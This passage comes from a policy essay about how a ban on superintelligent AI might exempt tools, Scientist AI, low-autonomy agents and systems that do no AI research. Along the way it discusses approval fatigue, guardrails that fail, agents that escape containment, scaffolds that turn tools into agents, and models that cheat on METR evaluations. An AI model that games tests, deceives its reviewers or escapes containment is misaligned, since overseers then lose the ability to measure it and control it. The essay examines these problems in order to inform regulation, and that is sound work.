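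Branwen's third premise is that the human eventually makes the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks. A defender of approval can reply that an approver under a ban, unlike a chess player trying to win, is there to stop unacceptable actions, and that the legislature may accept worse results in exchange. This reply assumes that the approver can recognise an unacceptable action, but a player who no longer understands why a move is good would probably not notice a sabotaged one either.

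Branwen says that an AI learns and reasons better if it can choose which parts of a problem to examine, how long to work on it, which data to learn from and which experiments to run. Suppose a chemist wants to locate the temperature at which a material changes, to within a thousandth of the possible range. This takes on the order of 1,000 tests at random temperatures, but only 10 if the chemist chooses each test to halve the remaining range. AlphaGo gained in a similar way. It reached professional level by imitating human games and became superhuman by playing against itself.

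But most of these choices take place inside a computer. A statute can let a model decide which words in a document to focus on and still forbid it to transfer money, and AlphaGo never needed to act outside the game of Go. Where outside data would help, Karnofsky's answer was that the tool could report which data would be useful and why, and people could collect it. That works for a chemist, with some delay, but less well for an AI learning to operate other people's software, which improves by trying things and seeing what happens.

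Branwen also gives a short proof that agents can never be inferior to tools. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough data it should match any tool where actions are useless and beat it where they help. He acknowledges that a reader could accept this and still think the two equally intelligent. The proof doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is, and a small advantage would be worth giving up for safety. Branwen lists Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

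The market so far supports Branwen's view, since AI companies have turned their general models into agents and sell them as such. His conclusion that users of agents will outcompete everyone else applies most strongly where restraint is voluntary. A ban removes that advantage wherever governments enforce it, but somebody would still profit from every small relaxation of the ban.

### Scientist AI

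The strongest modern candidate for a tool exemption is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would be general and highly capable, but would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a review by other researchers, calls it the most holistic framework they know of for making AI safe by design.

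Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such risks. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals by design, and its only actions are to compute probabilities in answer to questions.

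In the 2025 design, one component generates theories that could explain the available data, and another averages their predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. If two theories are equally plausible and only one predicts that a drug will poison a patient, the system should report about a 50 percent chance of harm. An ordinary neural network may settle on either theory and answer confidently.

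*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies how to train an AI that does not act on its own. Developers would first relabel the training data to separate facts from things people have said. A sentence praising a war would be treated as evidence that someone praised it, and the AI would learn to explain the statement instead of imitating it. Direct measurements and proved theorems may be labeled as facts.

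The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the AI for what happens after someone uses its predictions. AI companies commonly train chatbots on users' or raters' approval, which can teach a chatbot to flatter people. A consequence-invariant system would learn only from how well it explained a fixed set of data. It could predict that its own forecast would move a stock market, but nothing in its training would steer it toward one movement over another.

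The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, and the theorem does not show that either quantity is small. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards such coordination.

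The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. The last of these matters most to someone drafting an exemption. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, then have a program carry out each answer.

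Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail, which is another copy of Scientist AI that estimates the chance that a question or answer will cause harm and blocks it if the chance is too high. The same guardrail could check the actions of ordinary agents. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. Bengio and colleagues already require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. The critics respond that if a trustworthy AI that capable exists at similar cost, there is little reason to use the untrusted one, though companies that want software to act quickly would probably disagree. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component among several and would add independent verification and operational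 controls.

The system is still being built. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build it with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Canada has since promised 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate aim as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, which is more modest than a general Scientist AI. The 2026 paper gives requirements for relabelling the data but no finished algorithm. In 2025 the team said that researchers had tried the underlying probability methods only on short theories in particular fields. Nobody has yet shown that the design can match today's general models.

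Drafters could still use the proposal as the basis for a test of how developers train a model. Before training finishes, inspectors with access to the training code could check whether any reward depends on the effects of the model's answers. A protein-structure predictor would pass, while most commercial chatbots would fail. The law would need separate rules for agents built around an approved model. It would also need an explicit exemption, because a successful Scientist AI could surpass people at most intellectual tasks, and ControlAI's proposed prohibition would then forbid the system.

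### Three drafts of an autonomy rule

There is no general Scientist AI to exempt, so a ban passed soon would have to limit the autonomy of systems built from ordinary models. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, provides a scale of autonomy based on the role left to the user. The examples here apply that scale to a coding agent.

| Level | The user's role | Example |
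|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer requests one function at a time |
| 2 | Collaborator | The programmer and the agent share the work, and the programmer can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks the programmer for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only before risky steps or when it gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the programmer watches and can stop it |

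Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from how capable the system is. A statute could turn that choice into an exemption in at least three ways:

- **Approval.** An AI system is exempt if a person approves each consequential action before the system takes it.
- **Permissions.** An AI system is exempt if it can use only the tools, accounts and networks named in its registration, and cannot add to them.
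- **Task length.** An AI system is exempt if it cannot complete, without human help, tasks that would take a skilled person more than 24 hours.

The drafts treat the eight test systems quite differently.

| System | Approval | Permissions | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Exempt | Exempt | Doubtful, since finding one structure in a laboratory can take months |
| Large genome model | Exempt | Exempt | Doubtful for the same reason |
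| Self-driving car | Forbidden | Exempt if limited to driving controls | Exempt if each journey is a separate task |
| Customer-service chatbot | Exempt if staff approve refunds | Exempt if it can only read order records | Depends on the model and its tools |
| Coding agent | Exempt while approval is switched on | Depends on its access to the command line and internet | Depends on the model and scaffold |
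| Mathematical theorem prover | Exempt | Exempt | Forbidden if its proofs would take a mathematician days |
| AlphaEvolve | Exempt if test runs are not consequential | Exempt if tests run on an isolated computer | Probably forbidden |
| Small distilled general model | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt |

The approval rule permits everything up to level 4, one step below full autonomy, so its effect depends on what "consequential" means. A drafter could list consequential actions, such as spending money, contacting outsiders, changing records, operating machinery and running code outside an isolated test computer. Advice would stay off the list, even though it can have large effects. As Branwen notes, drivers who follow the same navigation program can change traffic across a city. Each driver has approved only a route, not the resulting traffic jam.

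The rule also needs to define a single action. If someone approves a 500-step plan with one click, the agent may find at step 40 that the plan no longer works and improvise the rest. A sensible draft would let people approve a whole plan but require new approval when the agent departs from it or reaches a listed action.

### Human approval at volume

Suppose a coding agent needs approval for 400 commands a day. A programmer who spends two minutes on each will need more than 13 hours. At five seconds each, the review will take 33 minutes, but the programmer will barely have time to read the commands.

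Doctors have faced a similar problem with software that warns them about unsafe prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of alerts. Many of these overrides were reasonable, because the software often warned about trivial risks. But clinicians who routinely dismiss trivial warnings may also dismiss an important one.

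People can also trust a machine too much even when they examine each case properly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 46 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent. The radiologists were trained to do the task without help, but someone approving an AI's plan may have no such training.

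Users of coding agents often stop approving each action. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had switched from checking each step to watching for problems. This may be a sensible way to supervise ordinary programming, but it moves the system from level 4 to level 5, which the approval rule would prohibit.

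Branwen describes the same drift in the American drone programme, where the air force struggled to hire enough pilots and operational pressure was reducing the remaining human control to a formality. His evidence is mostly individual cases, but the medical studies support the same conclusion.

Even a very good reviewer will miss a harmful request if there are enough of them. If a reviewer catches a fraction c of harmful requests, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n harmful requests gets through is 1 − c^n. With c = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 63 percent. The chance is probably higher if a capable AI is trying to deceive the reviewer, because the AI could learn which kinds of request succeed.

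A statute can require human approvers to do more than click a button. The EU AI Act requires at least two qualified people to confirm certain identifications made by remote biometric systems before anyone acts on them. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them, and a regulator could test approvers in the same way with harmless but suspicious requests. A company whose staff missed too many would lose its exemption. The law could also cap the number of requests per reviewer. Companies would then have to pay for more reviewers as their agents made more requests, which would encourage them to send people only the decisions that need human review.

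### The coding agent and its permissions

An autonomy rule has to apply to the whole system rather than the model alone, because the same model can operate at every level of the autonomy scale. It is a tool when a programmer asks it for a function and pastes the result into a file, and an agent when a scaffold runs its commands and returns the error messages to it.

The rule could require the maker of the scaffold to limit the agent's permissions. The agent might be allowed to edit one project on an isolated computer and run its tests, but not to reach the internet, use passwords or publish the program. As with the parcel company's chatbot, ordinary software can enforce these limits. An inspector can read the list of permissions, but would find little evidence of how closely a programmer was paying attention.

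Listing an agent's permitted tools does little to limit it if those tools are broad. A command line lets an agent run almost any program on the computer, and a web browser gives it access to email, banks and rented servers. Registering either as a single "tool" would exempt almost anything. The statute should therefore describe what the agent can do through each tool, including which addresses it can contact and how much it can spend. Individually harmless permissions can also create risks when combined. For example, an agent that can both read private files and send messages could leak the files.

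The isolation can fail too. Bengio describes incidents in which agents escaped containment, so a regulator could not assume that the registered limits hold in practice. Outside testers would have to try to break them with the strongest model the company intends to use.

A larger loophole is that users can write their own scaffold. If a company offers a powerful model as a question-answering service, a customer can write a program that sends it a goal, executes the reply and sends back the result. The company could look for this pattern in its records and close the account, and the law could require it to. Nobody can do this for a model whose weights are public, so an exemption for systems with limited permissions works best if people can reach the most capable models only through a supervised provider. The isolation would also need further conditions if the project were itself a program for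 training AI.

### Measuring autonomy by task length

A cap on task length tries to measure what the model could do alone, so removing the approval button would not change the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, publishes a suitable measure called the 50 percent time horizon. It gives a model tasks that skilled people have completed or whose duration experts have estimated, then fits a curve like this:

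probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the model's time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a model with a 24-hour horizon might take only one hour to finish a task that takes a person 24 hours.

The 24-hour cap would be difficult to use in court, as METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show. METR obtained a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The cap would exempt the model on the lowest figure and forbid it on the other two. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust.

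The dispute is about what cheating shows about a model's ability. If a model finds the answer file instead of solving the problem, a tester can reasonably count a failure, because the model has not shown that it can do the work. But a model that gets past the test's safeguards has shown some of the skill that a ban is meant to control. Scoring cheating as failure would also lower the model's measured horizon, so a developer could gain an exemption because its model cheated often. The statute should at least prevent that, for example by using the highest horizon figure or by refusing the exemption to any model that cheats beyond a set rate.

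Whether a model is exempt also depends on the success rate used to measure its horizon. If b were 1, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time would be a quarter of H. A 71-hour horizon would then shrink to about 18 hours, and a cap based on 80 percent reliability would exempt the same model. A legislature that fears a single successful escape might instead choose a success rate well below 50 percent, which would make the cap stricter.

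Task length also has little to do with autonomy in narrow systems. Biologists have spent months or years determining the structure of one protein, and AlphaFold can predict a structure in minutes without help, so a literal reading of the cap would forbid AlphaFold. The law could count only tasks that require a sequence of different decisions, such as building a program or managing a project, but it would then need an official set of tasks. Developers might train on that set, and new tasks lasting several days would be expensive to create because skilled people would have to complete them first.

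A regulator could more easily cap how long a system runs before a person must review its work. A timer can enforce this, and Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting AI to short planning horizons for a similar reason. But a system can do more work in an hour on faster chips, and a reviewer may renew the permission automatically. The horizon is less useful as the only boundary of an exemption than as a warning that a tool that seems harmless would be a powerful agent in another scaffold.

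### The self-driving car

Nearly everyone who proposes a ban wants self-driving cars to stay legal, but a driverless car operates at level 5. It controls its own speed and steering, and its passengers at most observe.

Asking someone to approve each manoeuvre would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and make it more dangerous. At 108 km/h, the car travels 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds a person might need to react. Passive supervision is also unreliable. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the employee who was supposed to watch the road looked at her phone. American investigators criticised Uber for failing to guard against this kind of complacency.

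Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents such as self-driving cars might be safe enough, because they lack the knowledge to do much else and their makers can limit their actions to driving. They warn that even narrow systems might collude, and say a Scientist AI could serve as a further check. A rule based on permissions fits this reasoning. It would let the car steer, brake, read its sensors and call for assistance, but require that it have no way to spend money or change its own software.

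Road law can supply the remaining conditions. Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, nobody has to approve each turn a self-driving vehicle makes, because the authorities approve the vehicle and an authorised company is responsible for how it drives. The Act also requires these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

If a manufacturer puts a general vision and language model in the car, the exemption should cover the car but not the model, because the manufacturer could copy the model to another computer and give it different tools. The same limit applies to the parcel company's chatbot.

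## Exempting AI that plays no part in improving AI

Some drafters would exempt an AI only if it plays no part in improving AI. This is because even a coding agent confined to one project on an isolated computer, which has spent no money and contacted nobody, may be helping to build a more capable system if the project is a program for training AI. The same agent would be harmless if the project were a tax calculator.

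The fear behind this condition is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. Der Spiegel (2026) describes a model that programs a more powerful copy of itself, which programs a still more powerful one, and so on. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has researched the idea for more than three decades, told the magazine that the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power.

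### Why drafters single out AI research

A regulator can correct a badly chosen threshold only if AI improves slowly enough. Suppose people need 12 months to produce a new generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. Five generations then take about 23 months instead of 60, and the last arrives about three weeks after the fourth. If each generation saves only 10 percent of the time, the five take about 49 months. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Researchers also have to test new ideas on chips, and producing ideas faster doesn't speed up those tests.

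Limits on computation would not prevent such an acceleration. Scher and colleagues warn that an AI able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for restrictions on hardware. In 2025 they cited independent forecasters whose median dates for this automation ranged from 2028 to 2033.

In a statement, people at the main Western AI laboratories say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They ask the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reprinted the statement in his newsletter on AI research.

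Drafters also worry that safety methods will not keep up. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues that developers train today's chatbots to behave by rewarding good answers, and that this method does little to deal with an AI that helps create a different, more capable one.

In a debate on Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page from a reference site on AI safety, one participant expects that AI that designs AI will not help people control the result. His example is Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which improved itself somewhat, but Lenat had to handle every problem of control. A critic replies that if people can control this year's systems, letting those systems help design next year's should not make control much harder.

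The critic does see a likely gap between measuring capability and judging control. A test can show that a new AI is more capable, but a human may have to judge whether it is under control, and that person may be too slow or may not understand the AI. This concession is enough to justify separate rules for AI research, because it gives legislators a reason to expect capability to improve faster than control.

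### Self-modification, successors and research tools

"AI improving AI" can describe at least three activities. An AI can modify itself by changing its own parameters or code while in use. It can help build a successor by writing the training program, producing the data or choosing the experiments for a different model. People can also use AI as a research tool, asking a chatbot to explain an error message or summarise a paper and then deciding for themselves what to try.

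A broad definition covers all three. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotates a policy framework which reports that early signs of recursive self-improvement, "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI", have already appeared. A chatbot that saves an AI researcher ten minutes would meet that description.

Research with AI tools can also lead to the superintelligence a ban is meant to prevent. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) recommend that people and AI do AI research together, from the first ideas to the experiments. They consider this safer and more achievable than AI improving itself, but they also want it to speed up AI research and lead to "co-superintelligence". Human involvement may make the research easier to supervise, but it does not keep the resulting AI below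 a legal limit.

A rule that banned only self-modification would still permit very powerful systems. Arbital describes "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI. Its builders understand its algorithms, monitor it continuously and do not let it modify itself extensively. Such an AI could be powerful because it runs on a very large cluster of computers, and the page gives the example of one that can work out how proteins fold and build nanotechnology. Its builders would forgo any gains from self-improvement and might lose to a less careful competitor, though a ban could remove that competitor.

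A developer who sincerely decides to build an AI that plays no part in improving AI may still fail. People cannot rewrite their own brains, but they invented calculators to do arithmetic in a way their brains do not. Similarly, an AI that cannot change its own parameters might write a program that trains a second model, and then use that model for help. The critic on Arbital sees no meaningful difference between an AI modifying itself and an AI designing other AI. For a ban, the critic is right, because the company gets a better model either way.

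### "Found systems" in ControlAI's plan

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* sets the condition that no AI may improve AI. starship006 explains that this condition is meant to keep feedback between generations of AI slow enough for people to supervise, and to stop a determined group from using AI to get past the other limits.

According to starship006, the plan forbids AI from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". Programmers could still let an AI write "trivial functions" or let GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, correct typing errors, but they could not let a language model optimise its own parameters.

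The blogger expects this boundary to be either far too strict to implement or far too weak to be useful. For example, a short function that tries different training settings is trivial to write, but the settings it finds may improve the model. Many programmers ask an assistant for a first version of their code and then edit it. They could have written it themselves more slowly, and the plan does not explain how much time an assistant must save before its role becomes "major". AI companies would fight the condition hard because it restricts their main work.

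In an online discussion in October 2024, one of the plan's authors replied that the condition applies only to "found systems", meaning AI found by mathematical optimisation rather than AI or other code written by people. The author said this made the policy much less burdensome, since it would affect a very small part of AI activity and leave most innocuous software alone. The critic then asked whether the definition included ChatGPT, whose parameters developers find by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. If so, the definition would include nearly every useful AI system, and the condition would still be fairly onerous.

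ChatGPT, AlphaFold and most modern spam filters fit the definition as described. The definition excludes ordinary software such as spreadsheets, compilers and hand-written chess programs, which a loose definition of AI might include.

But the condition restricts only what a found system does. A hospital that uses ChatGPT to draft letters is not improving AI, so it complies. The condition mainly burdens people who develop AI, whom the plan is intended to slow down. The critic's objection is therefore much more convincing as a warning about enforcement than as a defence of useful AI in general, where it is weak, because AI developers would have to give up or closely ration the tools they now use to write most of their software.

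A language model can qualify as known-algorithm AI in Arbital's sense because its developers understand the training algorithm. It is also a found system because they did not write the parameters that the algorithm produced. A statute should therefore specify whether it refers to the training program or the trained network. It should also include any system that contains a found model. Otherwise, a developer could put a language model inside a hand-written scaffold and claim that people had written the system.

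ControlAI's later paper, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, uses narrower wording, calling for a prohibition on precursors of superintelligence "such as automated AI research". This probably wouldn't cover typing aids, but a court would still have to decide how much human involvement stops research from being automated. If one approval per experiment were enough, companies could comply by hiring people to approve experiments without reviewing them.

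### MIRI's list of restricted research

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts research according to what it would achieve, regardless of who or what does it. Article VIII(1) lists four kinds:

- (a) better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing resources needed;
- (b) methods of spreading training over many sites that would let somebody build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or methods designed to evade the treaty's computing thresholds;
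- (c) advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components;
- (d) designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A new training method is restricted whether a person or an AI devised it, so a developer gains nothing by claiming that a human had the idea, and inspectors don't have to work out how much of it came from an AI. Scher and colleagues compare this with the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if a private company produces it by accident.

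ControlAI's condition, by contrast, would let people keep improving AI by hand, within the plan's other limits. Training would continue to get more efficient, though perhaps more slowly than it does now. MIRI's list would also stop much of that human research, which would leave less room for AI to improve but have greater drawbacks. The list also covers chip design, which a court might not regard as improving AI.

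The words "significantly" and "dramatically" in (a) leave a loophole for AI that makes many small improvements. Suppose an AI finds 100 changes that each cut the computation needed for training by 1 percent. No single change is dramatic, but if their effects compound, training would need only 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of the original computation. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The treaty text should therefore count related improvements together.

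The treaty's expert agency would classify restricted research as either banned or controlled, meaning that people may do it under monitoring. Governments would also have to provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. This would matter for an AI that searches for faster algorithms, since while working on a physics simulation it could find a method that also speeds up AI training.

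### Three simple rules and the facts of 2026

An exemption could require that an AI not modify itself, that it not contribute to AI development, or that it not double the pace of AI development. These rules would have very different effects on AI already in use.

A rule against self-modification would affect almost no current AI systems. Developers usually stop changing a model's parameters before release, so a chatbot's parameters stay the same when it talks to a customer. Clark quotes the start-up Noeri, which describes most AI as "trained once and then frozen". The rule would affect companies such as Noeri, which has raised $110 million to build models that keep learning, and it might also forbid a phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary. But it would exempt an agent that wrote the entire training program for a more powerful model, because the agent had not changed itself.

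A rule against any contribution to AI development would forbid ordinary coding assistants. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared programs, in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Some of that code may run billing pages and apps instead of training models, so the figure doesn't measure Claude's share of AI research. But a frontier company such as Anthropic could not comply with the rule without changing how it writes most of its software.

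A drafter who wants to keep coding assistants legal should apply the rule to particular uses of a model rather than to the model itself. A bank could then still ask Claude to repair its payroll program. If the rule applied to the model, Claude would lose its exemption for every use because some of its users develop AI.

The effects on the eight test systems are as follows.

| System | Exempt if it may not modify itself? | Exempt if it may not contribute to AI development? |
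|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes | Yes |
| Large genome model | Yes | Yes, unless its sequences train another model |
| Self-driving car | Yes, unless it learns while driving | Doubtful, since its recordings may train the next version |
| Customer-service chatbot | Yes | Yes as a system, but the model underneath may also write AI software |
| Coding agent | Yes | No, if AI developers use it |
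| Mathematical theorem prover | Yes | Doubtful, since its proofs can train other models |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | No |
| Small distilled general model | Yes | Doubtful, since it can write code and training data |

A rule against doubling the pace of AI development would probably exempt all eight. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that share represents time, and Claude did its part instantly and had no effect on the rest, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true gain could be larger, but a regulator could not prove a doubling from this figure.

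The doubling rule has other defects. Two AI systems might each make research 1.5 times as fast, and together 2.25 times as fast, without either breaking the rule. The rule also takes effect only after research has accelerated, when the company may already have a much better model.

Anthropic produced both sets of figures, and used its own models to rate how much work Claude led. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to report a high share, but under a ban it would have a reason to report a low one, perhaps by describing Claude's proposals as human decisions because somebody signed them. A legal limit based on such figures would need an outside auditor and a fixed method of counting.

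### AlphaEvolve

Several of the programs that AlphaEvolve found by automatic testing affected Google's own AI development, as Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up an important piece of code for training Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 23 percent. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, which implies the code had taken up about 5 percent of it. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips.

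AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has helped to train models in the same family. A rule against self-modification would exempt it, because it edits other programs and does not change its own models' parameters. A rule against any contribution to AI development would clearly forbid using it to help train Gemini models.

The gain was small. If every round saved another 1 percent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. Ordinary research saves 1 percent in less than four days, even at the lowest common estimate of progress in training methods, a factor of 3 each year. AlphaEvolve is evidence that AI can improve AI, but these results are very far from an intelligence explosion. A later version with better language models could do more, and the same exemption would cover it unless the law limited its use.

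"Major role" is ambiguous here because AlphaEvolve had the major role in writing the faster code but a minor one in producing Gemini as a whole. Under MIRI's list, a saving of 1 percent is probably too small for (a), while the circuit may fall under (d), which has no minimum improvement. The new method for assigning jobs isn't AI research in the usual sense, so it may fall outside all four categories even though it gives the company more computing power for training.

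A regulator could control AlphaEvolve fairly well through the program that automatically scores its proposals. Someone has to write that program, and it shows what the system is being used to improve, such as how fast Gemini trains. An exemption could require the operator to register each scoring program and forbid those that measure the training of general AI or the performance of AI chips.

Some scoring programs would still be ambiguous. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 tables of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. This was a problem in pure mathematics, but AI training consists largely of multiplying such tables. The regulator would have to consider both how much a result helps with training and the reason someone gives for seeking it.

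### Training data, tuning and chip design

Developers often use one model to write training data for another. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had used its reasoning model to help prepare about 800,000 examples, then trained smaller models on them. The AI's role in such cases is surely major, because it supplies most of what the new model learns. Developers also use AI to filter human writing, for example by discarding spam from a collection of web pages. This AI writes none of the training data, but its choices can make the next model noticeably better.

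A total ban on training with AI-generated data would be hard to obey, since the web now contains so much of it. A law could instead forbid developers from using AI to generate or select data to train a more capable general model. A hospital could then create artificial scans to train a tumour detector, and a company that unknowingly collected some machine-written web pages would not be breaking the law.

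By contrast, MIRI's earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes data selection and data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models". It excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. An AI that wrote better instructions for another AI would fall outside this definition, although good instructions and a good scaffold can make a model much more useful.

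Automated tuning raises the question of what counts as AI. A developer might write a short loop to test every combination of five learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the parameters, and four batch sizes, which set how many examples each step uses. Nobody would call the loop intelligent, and it isn't a found system because a person wrote it. More complex tuning programs fit a statistical model to past results and use it to choose the next test, so they contain a small found model.

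In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zoph and Le went further by training one neural network to propose designs for others. They tested 12,800 designs in one experiment. The network that proposed them was small and could do nothing else, but it was a found system with a major role in designing AI, so ControlAI's condition would forbid it. The same condition would allow the hand-written loop, even if the loop found equally good settings. MIRI's list would treat the two alike and restrict either one only if the result were a significant advance in general AI.

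Chip-design tools affect AI indirectly. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that a trained system could arrange the components of a chip in under six hours. Google used it on its AI chips, though other researchers have disputed how well it compares with conventional tools. An engineer can use the same software for a pacemaker, a phone or an AI processor. MIRI's category (d) handles this by restricting the AI processor and leaving the tool legal. A rule against AI that improves AI would have to state whether designing better chips counts as improving AI.

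### What an inspector could check

The self-modification rule is the easiest to enforce. An inspector can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anybody alters one parameter, then compute it again a month later and compare the two. This would not show whether the model had worked on designing its successor during that month.

Inspectors would need the developer's records to find out whether an AI had contributed to AI development. Programmers keep a history of every change to their code, and some coding agents add a note to the changes they write. But anyone can delete the note or retype the code. Logs from the company that runs the model are better evidence, because they contain the request, the answer and the time. An inspector could match an answer to a change made to the training program a few minutes later.

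Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies already monitor how people use their models, for example to detect attempts to make biological weapons, but say it is unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is. Even a complete log of use may not show whether a model helped improve AI, because a request to speed up matrix code could come from a weather service or a secret AI project.

Open models make the problem worse. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could run about 200 copies of DeepSeek-V3, each writing 100 tokens per second. This estimate uses the earlier formula for running language models and assumes a tenth of the throughput in the treaty's calculation. The owner would have few chips left for experiments, and the copies might not be good enough to discover anything important, but nobody outside would have a record of what the copies were working on.

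Inspectors could watch people instead. The draft treaty provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. They estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Intelligence services could track a significant fraction of the two smaller groups, and a large secret project would have trouble keeping all its members quiet.

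This method works less well as AI takes over more of the research. A project that once needed 200 specialists might need only 10, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape notice while working on unconventional kinds of AI. Their research ban would therefore be easiest to verify if it began before AI could do most of the research.

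To enforce a doubling rule, inspectors would have to know how fast research would have gone without AI. Researchers' own estimates are unreliable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 16 programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence of AI's effect in 2026, but the programmers' misjudgement is a reason not to base a legal limit on such estimates.

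A regulator could repeat such a trial inside an AI company, randomly allowing AI on some tasks and not others. The trial would take up the company's time, and short tasks might not show whether AI helps with choosing a research direction over several months. The results would still be better evidence than the company's own estimate.

The most practical rule would regulate how developers of large general models use AI. It could require them to keep complete logs, report which experiments an AI had proposed or run, and get permission before using a found system to design training methods. Inspectors would already be visiting these companies to check their chips. A bank or hospital that uses a coding assistant would have no new duties.

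## Exempting AI by what it cannot do

Purpose, breadth, computation, autonomy and a role in AI research are all proxies for dangerous ability, and a rule based on any of them sometimes forbids a harmless system. A genome model can exceed a computing cap, and a self-driving car acts without approval, but neither could escape human control. Drafters could avoid these errors by describing the dangerous ability itself, forbidding any AI that has it, and exempting any AI shown to lack it. The rule would also continue to cover that ability as more efficient training reduced the computation needed to produce it.

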